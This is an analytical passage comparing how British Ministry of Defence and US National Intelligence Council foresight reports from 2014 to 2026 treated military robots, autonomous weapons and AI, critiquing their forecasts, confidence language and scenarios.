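By 2014 robots had become much more prominent in the reports. The Ministry of Defence arranged the fifth edition around 13 themes and didn't give technology its own chapter because it thought technology was part of all of them. The fifth edition discusses robots mainly in "Automation and work", a chapter that also covers retirement ages, flexible contracts and 3-D printing. It mentions AI there, and briefly in the chapter on education, as a technology that would make robots and automated services more capable.

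The ministry defined robots, or "unmanned systems", as machines that can carry out complex tasks "without directly involving a human operator". Armed forces normally use "unmanned" more loosely, to include aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground. The ministry itself used the looser sense when it compared future unmanned ships with the "unmanned and remotely piloted platforms" already in the air. Its best-known forecast, that unmanned systems would be as common in 2045 as computers were in 2014, is therefore ambiguous. It could mean a world full of machines that act by themselves or a very different one full of remote-controlled machines.

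The ministry expected that by 2045 callers would probably be unable to tell an automated telephone operator from a human one. It also expected many more robots to be able to perceive their surroundings, make "limited decisions" and act on them. But in the chapter on education, it found it hard to imagine machines developing new ideas, showing empathy or taking responsibility by then. The ministry did not say what this implied for warfare, but a commander needs originality and must answer for the result, so machines with these limits would be more useful as fighters than as commanders.

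The ministry expected the amount of responsibility people gave robots to depend on the importance of the task and, above all, on trust. Trust would grow or shrink according to how well robots worked and learned. The ministry also expected some of the public to distrust and resist unmanned systems. These predictions allow for a long delay between developing a working robot and an army using it.

The passage on conflict begins with modest jobs for robots, clearing minefields and carrying supplies across dangerous ground. Unmanned vessels, perhaps small submarines that scout a hostile coast, would become as normal in navies as unmanned aircraft were in air forces. The ministry warned that driverless military vehicles might lag behind civilian ones, because crossing a battlefield is harder than driving on a road.

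It then discussed the infantry. Societies were becoming less willing to accept deaths in war, which might lead governments to send machines in place of soldiers. The ministry expected robots and people to fight in teams, "similar to the way that dogs and their handlers currently operate". A handler decides where the dog works and when it stops, but does not control each of its movements.

The chapter's dates for combat robots are harder to reconcile. In one place the ministry wrote that it was "even possible" that robots would take on combat roles by 2045, as if this were a remote prospect. In its summary of the implications for defence, it wrote that unmanned systems were likely to have an increasing role in combat. It also reported that some experts expected robots to begin replacing infantry in some rich countries' armies "within the next ten years".

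GST 5 took its ten-year forecast from a 2009 work by P. W. Singer, an American writer on military robots. It did not mention that ten years from Singer's work would be 2019, five years earlier than ten years from its own publication. It also took the comparison with dogs from Singer, whose work is the only source cited in the passage on conflict. The forecast therefore reached British planners second-hand and reflects the views of the people Singer consulted or agreed with.

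### Would machines decide to kill?

In 2014, the Ministry of Defence wrote that Western countries would probably keep humans in the decision-making loop for ethical reasons, but that other countries might be less willing to give up speed for accountability. It expected military decision-making to be likely to remain a "human preserve", at least in the West, although the fighting itself might no longer be one.

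The ministry did not specify which decisions it meant. If an officer orders a robot to clear a building, the robot might choose which of the people inside to shoot. Decision-making would in one sense remain human, because the officer made a military decision, but the machine would decide whom to kill. The phrase "in the decision-making loop" suggests a stricter rule, under which a person would approve each attack. The difference between these two readings is the main point in dispute about lethal autonomous weapons.

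The forecast also assumes that governments would keep their ethical limits when fighting a faster enemy. If two groups of armed drones meet and only one has to wait for an operator's approval, the other may fire first. A government that lost several such fights would be under great pressure to change its rules. The ministry described the trade-off between speed and accountability but did not consider whether one side's choice would force the other to follow.

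Restraint could last. Western governments answer to voters, and the ministry expected many voters to mistrust robots. Lawyers and commanders also want somebody to be responsible when an attack goes wrong. A force could let machines shoot down incoming missiles, where a delay of seconds may be fatal, and still require approval for attacks on people. GST 5 does not distinguish between kinds of target, so its forecast is too general to guide the design of a particular weapon.

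In the 2003 and 2007 editions, the ministry asked mainly what the technology would permit, and noted that there would be ethical and legal trouble. In the 2014 edition, it treated the use of the technology as a choice for governments, and expected them to choose differently from one another. It thought that a worldwide agreement on the law and ethics of military robots was unlikely, and that legislation was highly likely to fall behind the technology. It also asked whether the owner, the manufacturer or the programmer would be to blame if a robot malfunctioned, but did not answer.

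The Ministry of Defence was more specific about the political effects. It said that if machines did most of the fighting, the public might accept war more readily, and war might become more likely. One person could in theory operate a robotic army, which would give that person enormous power. The ministry thought authoritarian governments might find it easier to survive uprisings, because they would no longer depend on soldiers who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Small groups of insurgents or terrorists could also become more dangerous. Falling costs and easier manufacturing would make unmanned systems widespread and hard to regulate.

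These points are about people misusing obedient machines. The chapter has nothing like the 2007 shock in which AI surpasses its makers. In its one full scenario, machines do nearly all work, and rich countries support their citizens in comfort while poor countries face unrest and "anti-robot" movements.

| British edition | Statement | Date | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Remotely controlled weapon systems widely armed | 2015 | "Likely" (66–90 per cent) |
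| 2003 | AI technically able to make tactical decisions without humans | 2030 | "May" (no percentage) |
| 2007 | Networks that repair themselves | Within 10 years | "Likely" (over 60 per cent) |
| 2007 | Replication of genuine intelligence | Before 2035 | "Possible" (over 10 per cent) |
| 2007 | Lethal force without human intervention | None beyond the horizon | "Likely" (over 60 per cent) |
| 2014 | Robots begin to replace infantry in some rich countries | Within 10 years | Opinion of "some experts" |
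| 2014 | Some countries replace large numbers of military personnel with robots | 2045 | "Possibility" (no percentage) |
| 2014 | Military decisions remain human in the West | 2045 | "Likely" (no percentage) |

### The American editions and the British comparison

In the early years of *Global Trends*, American intelligence officials published a good deal about future weapons, but usually about missiles or weapons of mass destruction. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists two reports, from 1999 and 2001, on foreign ballistic missiles up to 2015. The 2000 edition of *Global Trends* also looked ahead to 2015. A conference report from 2000 is about China and weapons of mass destruction.

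The same list includes research and conference reports from 1999 to 2015. Twelve are about the effects of climate change on particular countries or regions, but none of the titles mentions AI, robots or autonomous weapons. This suggests that the intelligence agencies were not seeking public advice on AI, though titles are a rough guide and officials may have studied military robots in classified work.

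The 2008 edition fits this pattern. In the preface, the National Intelligence Council gave six examples of the drivers it had examined, none of which was a technology. They included globalisation, population change, climate change and the politics of energy supplies. Its example of a change that leaders could influence was the move away from fossil fuels. Apart from the single reference to AI, the council mostly described military technology that people could already buy or would soon be able to, such as satellite phones and commercial encryption.

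The council dealt with new technology separately, in a 2008 conference report called *Disruptive Civil Technologies*, which ODNI lists apart from the *Global Trends* editions. As its title indicates, the report covered civilian technology. This separation made the reports less useful to anyone interested in war, since a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse has much in common with one that carries ammunition. The British GST 5 covered both in the same chapter.

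Technology had a larger place in the American edition of 2012, *Global Trends 2030*. According to Defense Media Network, a trade publication, the edition had 15 pages on possible "game changers" in four areas of technology, including disease management and human augmentation. Its writer, addressing manufacturers, considered information technology and autonomous vehicles the most promising fields for defence companies' research spending. The council may not have ranked autonomous vehicles first, but by 2012 a reader from the defence industry could find them in *Global Trends* and consider them worth investing in.

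The British Ministry of Defence cited the American series on subjects other than AI and war. In 2007 it cited the 2004 edition for an estimate that renewable energy would meet only 8 per cent of the world's demand by 2020. In 2014 it cited *Global Trends 2030* on 3-D printing, a few pages before it relied on Singer for robots in combat.

The British differed most clearly from the Americans in estimating when machines might fight without human control and how likely this was, and in asking who would permit it. The Ministry of Defence had reason to do this because it wrote for the people who design British forces, who need to know whether a crewed vehicle will still be useful in 2040. The National Intelligence Council wrote for a new president's advisers, who have more use for an account of rising powers and energy supplies than for a forecast about infantry.

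Both organisations covered AI under other subjects rather than as a driver of change in its own right. The British put it under weapons technology in 2003, cognitive science in 2007 and the automation of work in 2014. The Americans put it in a box on conflict in 2008. As a result, each team described how AI might affect the subject at hand, and none set out the steps by which AI itself would improve. A planner in 2014 who wanted to know whether robots would replace infantry by 2024 or by 2045 had no intermediate signs to watch for, such as the first robot able to cross rough country alone or to recognise a surrender.

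## How did the reports treat military AI between 2017 and 2021?

AI became much more prominent soon after the British edition of 2014, mainly because of deep learning. In this method, software with many layers of simple calculating units learns patterns from large numbers of examples. Deep learning made computers far better at recognising faces and speech, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Three editions followed before ChatGPT appeared: the American ones of 2017 and 2021 and the British one of 2018.

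The US National Intelligence Council wrote much more about AI between 2017 and 2021 than in 2008, when it mentioned the subject once. In 2017 it worried mostly about AI's effect on jobs. In 2021 it predicted that AI would give strong advantages to countries that built it into their armed forces, and it discussed autonomous weapons in a separate paper. But the council expected AI to change war mainly by improving other weapons.

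### 2017: AI and jobs, robots and war

The National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* in January 2017. Gregory Treverton, then the council's chairman, explained that the title had no year because a year would convey "a false precision", though the summary looks ahead to 2035.

That summary describes seven trends. Under technology, the council wrote that automation and AI threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust. Under conflict, it listed long-range precision weapons, cyber attacks and robotic systems that could strike a country's infrastructure from far away, but it did not mention AI.

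The main text has the same division. The council wrote that AI and other innovations threatened "vast swaths of current jobs", including office work, and that falling wages could reduce income tax revenue. It also warned that without regulatory standards, AI was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", even if it was less capable than the human intellect.

This danger is nearer than the British "Doomsday Scenario" of 2007, which depended on machines surpassing people. But the council did not explain how a less capable machine would do the harm. It could have meant a driverless lorry that fails to see a pedestrian, or an armed robot that mistakes a farmer for a soldier. Its next sentence is about the economic cost of robots that cannot work together, so the council was probably thinking of civilian products. It also wrote that AI, synthetic biology and genome editing posed "real" existential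 risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival. It gave no date in these passages for AI that would equal human intelligence.

Later in the report, under "War From Afar", the council argued, much as the British had in 2014, that robots and precision missiles make it easier to start a war because the attacker risks fewer lives. Fighting would then shift from clashes between armies to attacks from a distance, especially in the first phase of a war. If both sides in a crisis had long-range precision weapons, each would have a reason to fire first and would try to destroy the satellites and command networks that guide the other's weapons.

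The argument does not depend on AI, since an aircraft flown by a pilot in a distant bunker protects the attacker's personnel just as an autonomous one does. But remotely controlled weapons need the communications that the council expected enemies to attack. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot loses control of the aircraft, while an aircraft that can navigate and choose targets by itself can continue its mission. That gives armed forces a strong reason to want autonomy. The council had described both the weapons and the attacks on their communications, but it did not draw this conclusion.

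The council was wary of giving dates. It called predicting the effects of technology "a hard game", noting that cold fusion had never arrived while other changes had gone faster and further than experts imagined. But it was definite that technological change would "continue to far outpace" the ability of governments and international bodies to set rules for subjects such as AI.

### 2018: automation in GST 6

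The British Ministry of Defence launched GST 6 in October 2018 after two years of work. During that time, the University of Queensland reported on a web page that AI was "coming of age" and that growing computing power, connectivity and data would automate many mid-skilled jobs. It also cited China's position as the world's leading buyer of industrial robots as a sign that economic power was moving away from the West. British foresight, like American, thus continued to approach AI in economic terms.

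The contents list of the published edition supports this. Two of the Ministry of Defence's 16 numbered headings are "Greater automation and an increasingly diverse workforce" and "Managing technological change". The first pairs automation with employment, as GST 5 did in 2014.

GST 6 also introduced an "impact and uncertainty" analysis, which the Ministry of Defence said "helps to quantify how confident we can be" in its understanding of the key drivers. Population growth, for instance, has a large impact and is fairly predictable, because many of the people who will be adults in 2050 are already alive. AI might have as large an impact, but experts disagree widely about how fast it will improve.

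Rating drivers by importance and uncertainty again gave readers some indication of confidence, four years after the ministry had dropped its percentages. But a rating for a driver is much broader than a probability for an event. Two technologies could both rate as important and uncertain even if one was five years away and the other 25, and a navy choosing a ship's weapons would need to know how far away each one was.

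The edition may have affected policy on military robots. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Secretary to launch report warning of future threats to UK* (2018), the influence of this work was evident in the ministry's strategies for the Arctic and space and in its "approach to future autonomous systems". Few claims about the series' influence are this specific, but the ministry did not say what it would have done differently without GST 6.

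### 2021: AI in *Global Trends 2040*

In March 2021 the National Intelligence Council examined three fields of technology individually in *Global Trends 2040*. It chose AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing after consulting technology leaders. It described AI's effects on work, data, privacy, ethics and warfare.

In a two-sentence passage on warfare, the council confidently predicted that AI "will confer strong advantages" on countries that build it into their military systems, and that it will improve existing weapons, defences and security systems. The council also thought "counter-AI techniques" were likely to emerge. An army might, for example, paint its tanks with patterns that make an enemy's image-recognition software classify them as buses.

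The council also warned that widespread adoption of AI, "particularly in warfare", would increase the risk of deliberate misuse and of "unintended engagement or escalation". "Engagement" is the military term for an attack, so this includes a machine firing when nobody meant it to. The council added that people often cannot see how an AI system reaches its decisions, which makes unexpected results more likely.

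The council wrote that the time needed to develop, deploy, mature and retire technologies in general was shrinking "from decades to years and sometimes faster". It did not consider how armed forces, which take a long time to buy weapons, would keep up.

The National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Dynamics* gives the fullest account of why armies might hand decisions to machines, in its chapter on international politics. It argued that wars between states were likely to escalate faster and with less warning, which would leave leaders less time to respond and put them under pressure to delegate or even automate some decisions. Cheap sensors would add to the pressure by producing so much data that many armed forces would struggle to make sense of it without AI.

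An air-defence headquarters might receive thousands of sensor reports in two minutes and have to tell a minister whether an attack has begun. An AI system could sort the reports in time when the staff could not, but if it mistook a flock of birds for missiles, nobody would have time to check. A government that adopts AI to cope with fast wars could also help to make them faster. The council thought that greater speed would probably raise the risk of miscalculation and of accidental escalation to full-scale war.

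The National Intelligence Council doubted that treaties would solve the problem soon. Governments define AI differently, the same technology has commercial uses, and governments rely on companies, many of them international, to develop it. An inspector can count missile launchers, but software that sorts photographs of vehicles may differ little from software that sorts photographs of fruit. The council acknowledged, however, that states might become more willing to agree on limits after a crisis showed them the harm of having none.

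The National Intelligence Council expected that most terrorist attacks over the next 20 years would probably still involve guns and improvised bombs, which are easy to get and reliable. But it wrote that vehicles guided with the help of AI "could enable a single terrorist to strike dozens of targets" in one incident.

### What the council wrote about AGI

In *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council defined artificial general intelligence as a system that "may match or exceed" a human's capacity to understand and learn. This definition is loose because it covers both a machine as capable as an ordinary person and one far more capable than anyone. The report does not use the term superintelligence in its discussion of AI.

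A chart shows machine intelligence rising over time, from aeroplane autopilots and antilock brakes through spam filters and voice recognition to autonomous vehicles. All of these are narrow AI, which performs one specific task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes next on the chart, with a note that its "emergence and capability are unclear". The time axis runs from 1970 to 2060, but the council gave no date for AGI and no probability that it would arrive by 2040, the edition's horizon.

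"Unclear" was an honest answer, because experts disagreed by decades, but the council could have made it more useful by describing what an armed force should do if AGI came in 2030 and what it should do if AGI came after 2060. It could also have named signs that AGI was getting closer. One possible sign was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI published in May 2020 that could write essays, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. The technology chapter mentions no language models. GPT-3 came out ten months before the report, which may have been too late for a team that was already drafting, but it was a poor fit for the report's chart, which shows every existing system as performing one task.

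At the end of the chapter, the council listed "runaway AI" as an existential risk, along with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It did not define the term, which usually means AI that people can no longer control. It described the four risks as improbable, difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and advised governments to work out how to reduce them in advance. Like the British edition of 2007, the report did not connect this danger with the military uses of AI it described elsewhere.

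### AI in the five scenarios

The National Intelligence Council mentioned AI in only two of the edition's five scenarios, both times as an economic technology. In "Renaissance of Democracies", democratic countries coordinate their research on AI, biotechnology and other fields, which leads to an economic boom. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in several technologies, including AI. In "Separate Silos", AI, new energy technology and 3-D printing help to keep the closed economic blocs viable. The council did not mention AI in the other three scenarios, "A World Adrift", "Competitive Coexistence" and "Tragedy and Mobilization".

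No scenario includes AGI or a war in which AI matters, though the scenarios contain plenty of conflict. In "A World Adrift", China's economic and military pressure forces Taiwan into talks on unification by 2035. In "Separate Silos", rival blocs fight small wars over scarce resources, and more countries acquire nuclear weapons.

The questions behind the scenarios help to explain the gap. The council asked how severe global challenges would be, how states and other groups would engage with the world, and what states would prioritize, but not how fast technology would advance. Technological progress varies between the scenarios mainly because of politics. Open democracies innovate quickly, for example, while closed blocs that cannot attract foreign talent fall behind. No scenario covers the reverse case, in which a sudden advance in AI upsets the balance of power. A planner could therefore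 test a new fleet against all five scenarios without considering how it would fare if AI improved much faster than expected.

### Hardware, software and users

The National Intelligence Council examined weapons in much more detail in a companion paper, *The Future of the Battlefield*. The council's Strategic Futures Group wrote it with help from outside experts and intelligence analysts. The paper covers how people will fight over the next two decades but has little on why wars start.

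It divides warfare into three parts. Hardware means weapons and technologies. Software here means doctrine and training, or how forces use their hardware. Users are the states and other groups that fight. The council illustrated the scheme with 1919, when anyone could have predicted that tanks, aircraft, aircraft carriers and submarines would fight in the next great war, since all of them existed. The difficult questions were how each country would use them and which would prove most effective.

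The council then divided hardware into four areas.

| Area | What it covers | Examples | Part played by AI and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Finding the enemy, communicating, directing operations | Cheap sensors that make submarines easier to detect | AI could help with constant surveillance and with decisions |
| Lethality | The damage weapons do | Hypersonic missiles, lasers, high-power microwaves | None described |
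| Autonomy | Who, or what, fights and decides | Unmanned vehicles, swarms, autonomous weapons | Central |
| Sustainability | Supplying and supporting forces | 3-D printing, small nuclear reactors | Unmanned vehicles carry supplies |

The council treated AI as one of several technologies. It wrote that autonomous systems are "not new kinds of weapons but are enabling technologies", which let existing vehicles and aircraft operate with less human involvement, for longer and in more dangerous places. In the paper's opening summary, AI, automation and better sensors combine with hypersonic missiles and other advanced technologies to make weapons faster, more accurate and more destructive.

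The council made bolder claims for two other technologies. Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way, had the potential to "revolutionize offense". Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, could do the same for defence, because each shot would cost almost nothing and travel at the speed of light. The council also noted that lasers need electrical power and a clear line of sight, and that smoke or a reflective surface may defeat them. The US Navy had tested a laser on the USS *Portland* in May 2020 and reported that it disabled a drone, but directed-energy weapons were still unproven in combat.

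Treating AI as an enabler makes some sense, because AI has no explosive force and needs a sensor to find a target and a weapon to hit it. But an enabling technology can matter more than any single weapon because it affects so many of them, and the council wrote that AI had "widespread applicability to many different functions". AI also fits badly into the scheme because, unlike a tank in 1919, it could help commanders decide how to use it. If it advises them and plays through their war games, it helps to produce the doctrine that the council called software, and it may take over some of the users' decisions. The paper discusses AI only under hardware.

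This is clearest in the four concepts of how armed forces might fight, none of which mentions AI. In "fast offense", an attacker destroys military and civilian sites with hypersonic and other missiles before the defender can respond. In "zone defense", a small state protects its own territory with large numbers of cheap drones, which stay close to home and so do not need big airframes and fuel tanks. In "distributed warfare", forces spread out so that accurate missiles cannot destroy them together. "Hybrid" conflict is fought partly through proxies, cyber attacks and sabotage.

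Distributed warfare depends on communications. The council warned that if an enemy cut them, the force could fall apart into "a disconnected and broken mosaic". Machines that could keep working towards a commander's aim without a radio link would reduce that danger. The council did not mention this obvious military use of AI here, nor had it in 2017.

### Autonomous weapons by 2040

The council wrote that some countries "may not be concerned" about keeping humans in the loop when weapons fire. It therefore thought it "possible" that by 2040 "truly autonomous, lethal weapons could roam the battlefield" and choose their own targets, despite legal and ethical objections.

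The words "may", "possible" and "could" make this a weak forecast. The council gave a date but no percentage. In 2007 the British had rated machines that could kill without human intervention as likely, without saying when they would appear.

The forecast is also vague about which weapons it covers. Autonomous weapons already existed under a broad definition. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, without an operator approving each attack. "Truly autonomous" and "roam" suggest something more ambitious, such as an armed vehicle that moves through a town and decides who is a combatant, but the council did not specify what a weapon would have to do to qualify.

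It was more confident about other uses of AI and robots, as its choice of words in the paper and the technology chapter shows.

| Development | Strength | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives strong advantages to armed forces that adopt it | "Will" | None |
| More unmanned land vehicles, ships and submarines | "Likely" | Next two decades |
| AI-derived military decisions draw on satellite data in real time | "Likely" | By 2040 |
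| Swarms whose members communicate and change tactics | "Could" | None |
| Lethal weapons that choose their own targets | "Possible" | By 2040 |

The council expected unmanned vehicles to take on dull and dangerous work first, such as carrying supplies, clearing mines, scouting enemy bunkers and searching for submarines. The US Army was about to field a robotic "mule" the size of a small car to haul equipment for infantry. GST 5 describes a similar sequence, with mine clearance and supply coming before combat.

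Swarms were closer to existing practice. In the autumn of 2016, during the battle to retake Mosul, Iraq, from Islamic State, at least a dozen drones attacked US special forces with grenades and improvised bombs. The council counted this as an attack by a small swarm, but expected the real power of swarms to come from coordination. For example, if defenders shot down the drones approaching from the north, the rest could share this information and attack from the south. Drones with separate pilots can overwhelm a defence by numbers, but they cannot easily react together in seconds.

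### Command decisions and unexpected input

The council wrote that AI could support people with "decisionmaking tools" or serve as "a decisionmaking engine itself". A tool might rank three possible routes for a convoy and leave an officer to choose one, while an engine would choose the route and send the convoy. The council wrote that China was pursuing AI for command decisions as well as for data analysis, war games and training.

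By 2040, the council added, decisions derived from AI were likely to use satellite data in real time. It hedged only about the satellite data and took for granted that AI would contribute to military decisions. It was less sure that AI would choose whom to kill. The British had expected in 2014 that humans would continue to make military decisions, at least in the West. Both expectations could be right if AI only advises, but a commander who has seconds to respond may do little more than approve the machine's recommendation.

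But the council also warned that machine learning systems, which include deep learning systems, "excel at well-bounded tasks" but make mistakes when the input is confusing or unexpected. This happens because they learn from examples. Engineers show a system thousands of labelled pictures, perhaps of tanks and lorries, and it adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. It learns whatever patterns separate those pictures, which may include the desert behind the tanks. It may then misidentify, with high confidence, a tank in a snow-covered wood or under a heap of branches.

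Battle produces many such surprises, some of which enemies create on purpose. The council imagined autonomous weapons that, overwhelmed by the chaos of combat, "either shut down, wander off, or even begin targeting friendly forces". A weapon's owner would lose some firepower if it shut down, but commanders could withdraw the whole type if one attacked its own side.

This was a sound description of machine learning in 2021 and a good reason not to rush autonomous weapons into service. It is less useful as a guide to 2040, because the council called the weakness a hurdle that AI "must overcome" but did not estimate when, if ever, engineers would overcome it. The forecast about autonomous weapons depends heavily on the answer. Armies that care about their own soldiers may keep such weapons away from crowded battlefields if the weakness lasts. If engineers overcome it, the remaining obstacles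 are law, ethics and trust.

### Who would benefit, and would wars end sooner?

The council expected hypersonic missiles to stay mostly with great powers and rich states, while poorer states and armed groups could exploit cheap automated systems and cyber tools. It thought weaker powers might be more inventive because they have less to lose and fewer old weapons to maintain. It cited Iran's 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which combined armed drones with cruise missiles and briefly shut down more than 5 per cent of world oil production. It also thought private military companies might find new uses for the technology before state armies did, and could rent out robotic weapons to governments that had none.

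Under this forecast, adoption would be uneven, and the first users might not be the countries that developed the technology. A planner who watched only rival great powers could therefore miss them.

The companion paper attributes the risk of escalation mainly to missiles. If hypersonic weapons prove as hard to stop as people expect, they would be ideal for a first strike, and a leader in a crisis might fire early for fear of losing them. The other danger is a misjudged provocation, such as a cyber attack on a power station that the victim treats as an act of war. The passage does not mention AI, although the council had warned in the main volume that faster wars would push leaders to automate decisions. The omission matters because governments can reduce the fear of a first strike by hiding or dispersing their missiles, but that does not stop a warning system from misreading its data.

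The council expected the new weapons to make combat more deadly, "though not necessarily more decisive". A war between great or medium powers could be extremely violent from the first day and still last a long time without a clear winner. Leaders have often gone to war believing they had a winning technology, and some were wrong. In 1941 Japan crippled the American battleship fleet at Pearl Harbor and killed more than 2,400 people, but the United States fought on. The council accepted that a future victim of such an attack might give up instead, out of shock or because it had lost the means to fight.

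In the main volume, the National Intelligence Council gave a more practical reason for long wars. Advanced weapons are expensive and slow to replace, so their effect may fade as the two sides use up their own stocks and destroy each other's. This reasoning fits hypersonic missiles better than small drones, which a country can build by the thousand. In a long war, cheap machines with good software could become more important as the expensive weapons ran out, and they could be updated with better AI during the fighting.

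## How did British reports change after ChatGPT?

The British Ministry of Defence changed its view of AI a good deal between GST 7 (September 2024) and FOEs 2040 (March 2026). GST 7 treats AI mostly as a civilian technology and expects armed forces to change gradually. FOEs 2040 judges superintelligence feasible by 2040, expects people to hand more of each operation to machines if the machines prove better, and warns that AI could contribute to a war nobody wants. Neither report says when AGI might arrive or examines how its conclusions would change if AI improved much faster or more slowly than expected.

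### Four pages in GST 7

The section on AI fills just under four of GST 7's 456 pages. It is in a chapter on information and technology that also covers batteries, driverless vehicles, artificial organs and bioweapons. AI comes up in other chapters too, but the Ministry of Defence did not make it a separate driver of change. In its official summary, the ministry placed AI under "technological advances and connectivity", at the end of a list that begins with sensors, data and storage.

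The section opens with a warning that AI "is developing faster than the associated governance structures". Most of the rest is about products for consumers and businesses. The ministry thought the number of devices able to run AI without a connection to a distant server could triple by 2030. Its examples were smart clothing, contact lenses and health apps, not armed drones, which are an obvious use because an enemy may jam their radio links.

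The firmest forecast is that AI's capacity was likely to "surpass that of a human on image-based tasks by 2030". It will be hard to judge because "image-based tasks" covers so much. Software had already beaten a human benchmark in 2015 on one well-known test, sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Telling from drone video whether a man is carrying a rifle or a spade is also an image-based task, but a much harder one. The ministry supported the forecast with a July 2023 news article whose headline is about GPT-3 matching college undergraduates at reasoning, not about images. OpenAI had released GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, four months earlier.

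The ministry then discussed generative AI, which produces text, pictures, sound and video. Its examples included digital copies of dead actors, better film dubbing, museum displays and help for people with impaired speech. It named ChatGPT and Google's Bard as tools for finding data, writing reports and handling business transactions, although Google had renamed Bard "Gemini" seven months before GST 7 came out. It added that by 2055 such tools might be helping to break down language barriers, a very cautious forecast given that chatbots could already translate between dozens of languages in 2024.

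The ministry listed job losses, faked videos, election disinformation and biased algorithms among the risks. It also described a case from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which software that assessed chest X-rays scored patients as more seriously ill if they had been lying down for the scan, because the critical patients in its training examples had been lying down. A targeting system could learn a false clue in the same way. The National Intelligence Council had warned in 2021 that machine learning makes mistakes when its input is unexpected.

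The section seems dated partly because of its sources. Its notes cite 25 works, 20 from 2022 or earlier, five from 2023 and none from 2024. The ministry therefore seems to have added ChatGPT to an existing account of AI based mainly on older research.

### Self-coding AI and computer games

The ministry wrote that, in the longer term, generative AI able to "self-code or self-develop", that is, to write and improve its own software, was "not an implausible development". This was the section's most far-reaching statement and one of its most hesitant. The ministry's first example of what such a system might change was the computer games industry, where it could give each player a personalised game. It then mentioned virtual holidays in space, jobs in virtual worlds and algorithms that know more about people than people know about themselves.

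These examples leave out the consequence that matters most for forecasting. If an AI system can improve AI software, the improved system may be better at making the next improvement, and progress could accelerate. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. It might not happen quickly, because developers also need chips, electricity and time for experiments. But if it did, many of the report's other forecasts about technology would come true much earlier than predicted, which would affect long-term plans such as a navy's design for a 2045 ship.

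The section does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. The ministry came closest to a general warning about 35 pages later, in a closing essay on how the world might build trust. It wrote that an "unrestricted and competitive approach" to developing AI could create risks with global consequences, and suggested that rival powers might work together on safety.

The Ministry of Defence's list of "big questions" about the future included whether Moore's law would still be relevant and how far the physical and virtual worlds would blur. The ministry thought the technical uncertainties were perhaps less important than how people, societies and states adapt. On this view, the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of technical progress, which is reasonable for most equipment. But by 2024 Moore's law was a poor guide to AI progress, because it concerns single chips, and developers were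 also buying many more chips and finding better training methods.

In March 2024 the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign Office commissioned a short study from RAND Europe, a research institute, on the strategic risks and opportunities of military AI. GST 7 may therefore have treated the subject briefly because the RAND study was to cover it. The brevity was still a drawback, because the ministry expected GST 7 to be "an important body of evidence" for the wider Strategic Defence Review.

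### Why armed forces would automate, and how fast

In a separate chapter on conflict and security, the ministry expected the populations of many rich countries to grow more slowly or start shrinking by the middle of the century, leaving armed forces with fewer young people to recruit. The ministry wrote that automated and autonomous equipment could therefore become "a necessity for some governments and a source of advantage for others". A country short of recruits might need uncrewed ships just to keep its fleet at its present size, while a country with plenty of recruits could use them to expand its fleet.

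The ministry looked at American and Chinese research budgets for 2023 to judge what governments would buy. It concluded that drones, wide-ranging surveillance, teams of humans and machines, and AI that helps commanders were likely to become more common in military operations by 2055. The technology chapter predicted that people would see machines as partners rather than tools, and that engineers would work on helping people and machines anticipate each other's decisions. In 2014 the ministry had compared robots to dogs working under a handler, a role with much less freedom than that of a partner that makes "advanced" decisions.

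The ministry expected governments to automate to different degrees, depending on the relative cost of machines and personnel, how many casualties their societies would accept, legal and ethical concerns, and results in combat. If one country's autonomous drones defeated a larger conventional force, other governments would probably buy similar drones quickly, but they might stop ordering them if the drones attacked their own side. The ministry thought these differences could add to instability by making the balance of military power harder to judge.

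The ministry wrote that transitions to new military technology "are likely to be gradual", because equipment takes a long time to develop and buy and because money is short. In brackets, it made an exception for times "when major combat operations force more rapid change". That exception is large because the chapter is about war. On the next page, in the caption to a photograph of drones made in Cyprus for Ukraine, the ministry called rapid mass production and procurement a "defining feature" of the war in Ukraine.

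The chapter also describes AI as making other dangers worse. The ministry wrote that a cyber attack might one day do damage "of existential proportions", particularly if AI widened what attackers could do. In its chapter on technology, it warned that AI was among the advances making biological weapons easier to obtain. It also thought AI could give small groups some of the intelligence-gathering ability that only states used to have. For example, a militia that can buy satellite pictures and use software to search them for parked aircraft doesn't need a large staff of trained analysts. These passages describe what people might do with AI, and they would hold even if AI had stopped improving in 2024.

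### No pathway for AI

GST 7 has five scenarios, which the ministry called pathways. Each describes how the world order might change by 2055, lists signs to watch for, and gives a short analysis.

| Pathway | What happens | Closest reference to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation | Climate change, organised crime, a pandemic and failures in space push states to cooperate | A global agreement on regulating technology |
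| The current system endures | The United States and its partners preserve the existing order | Other countries want access to shared technology |
| Changing spheres of influence | China leads a Eurasian bloc that grows into a new order | China takes the lead in setting technical standards |
| Competition and decoupling | World trade breaks up, and a regional war has global effects | Novel weapons spread |
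| Incremental instability | Companies, cities and criminal groups take over from failing states | Companies take the lead in regulating technology |

The ministry did not mention AI in any of the five. The omission is most surprising in the first, which is about threats serious enough to unite rival powers. The British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, ten months before GST 7 came out, because it thought AI might be such a threat.

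The gap results from how the ministry built the pathways. It used a model from GST 6 with two variables: whether power is concentrated in states or spread among many actors, and whether those actors cooperate or compete. Technology is not a variable, so AI improves at the same unstated speed in all five worlds. The National Intelligence Council's 2021 scenarios have the same weakness.

The ministry did not suggest that users add AI to GST's pathways, so a planning team that used them as printed could test a whole force without asking what would happen if AI advanced sharply. The ministry could reply that GST is about world order and that users can add AI themselves. A team could usefully run the fourth pathway, which ends in a major war, once with the AI of 2024 and once with machines that can direct a campaign.

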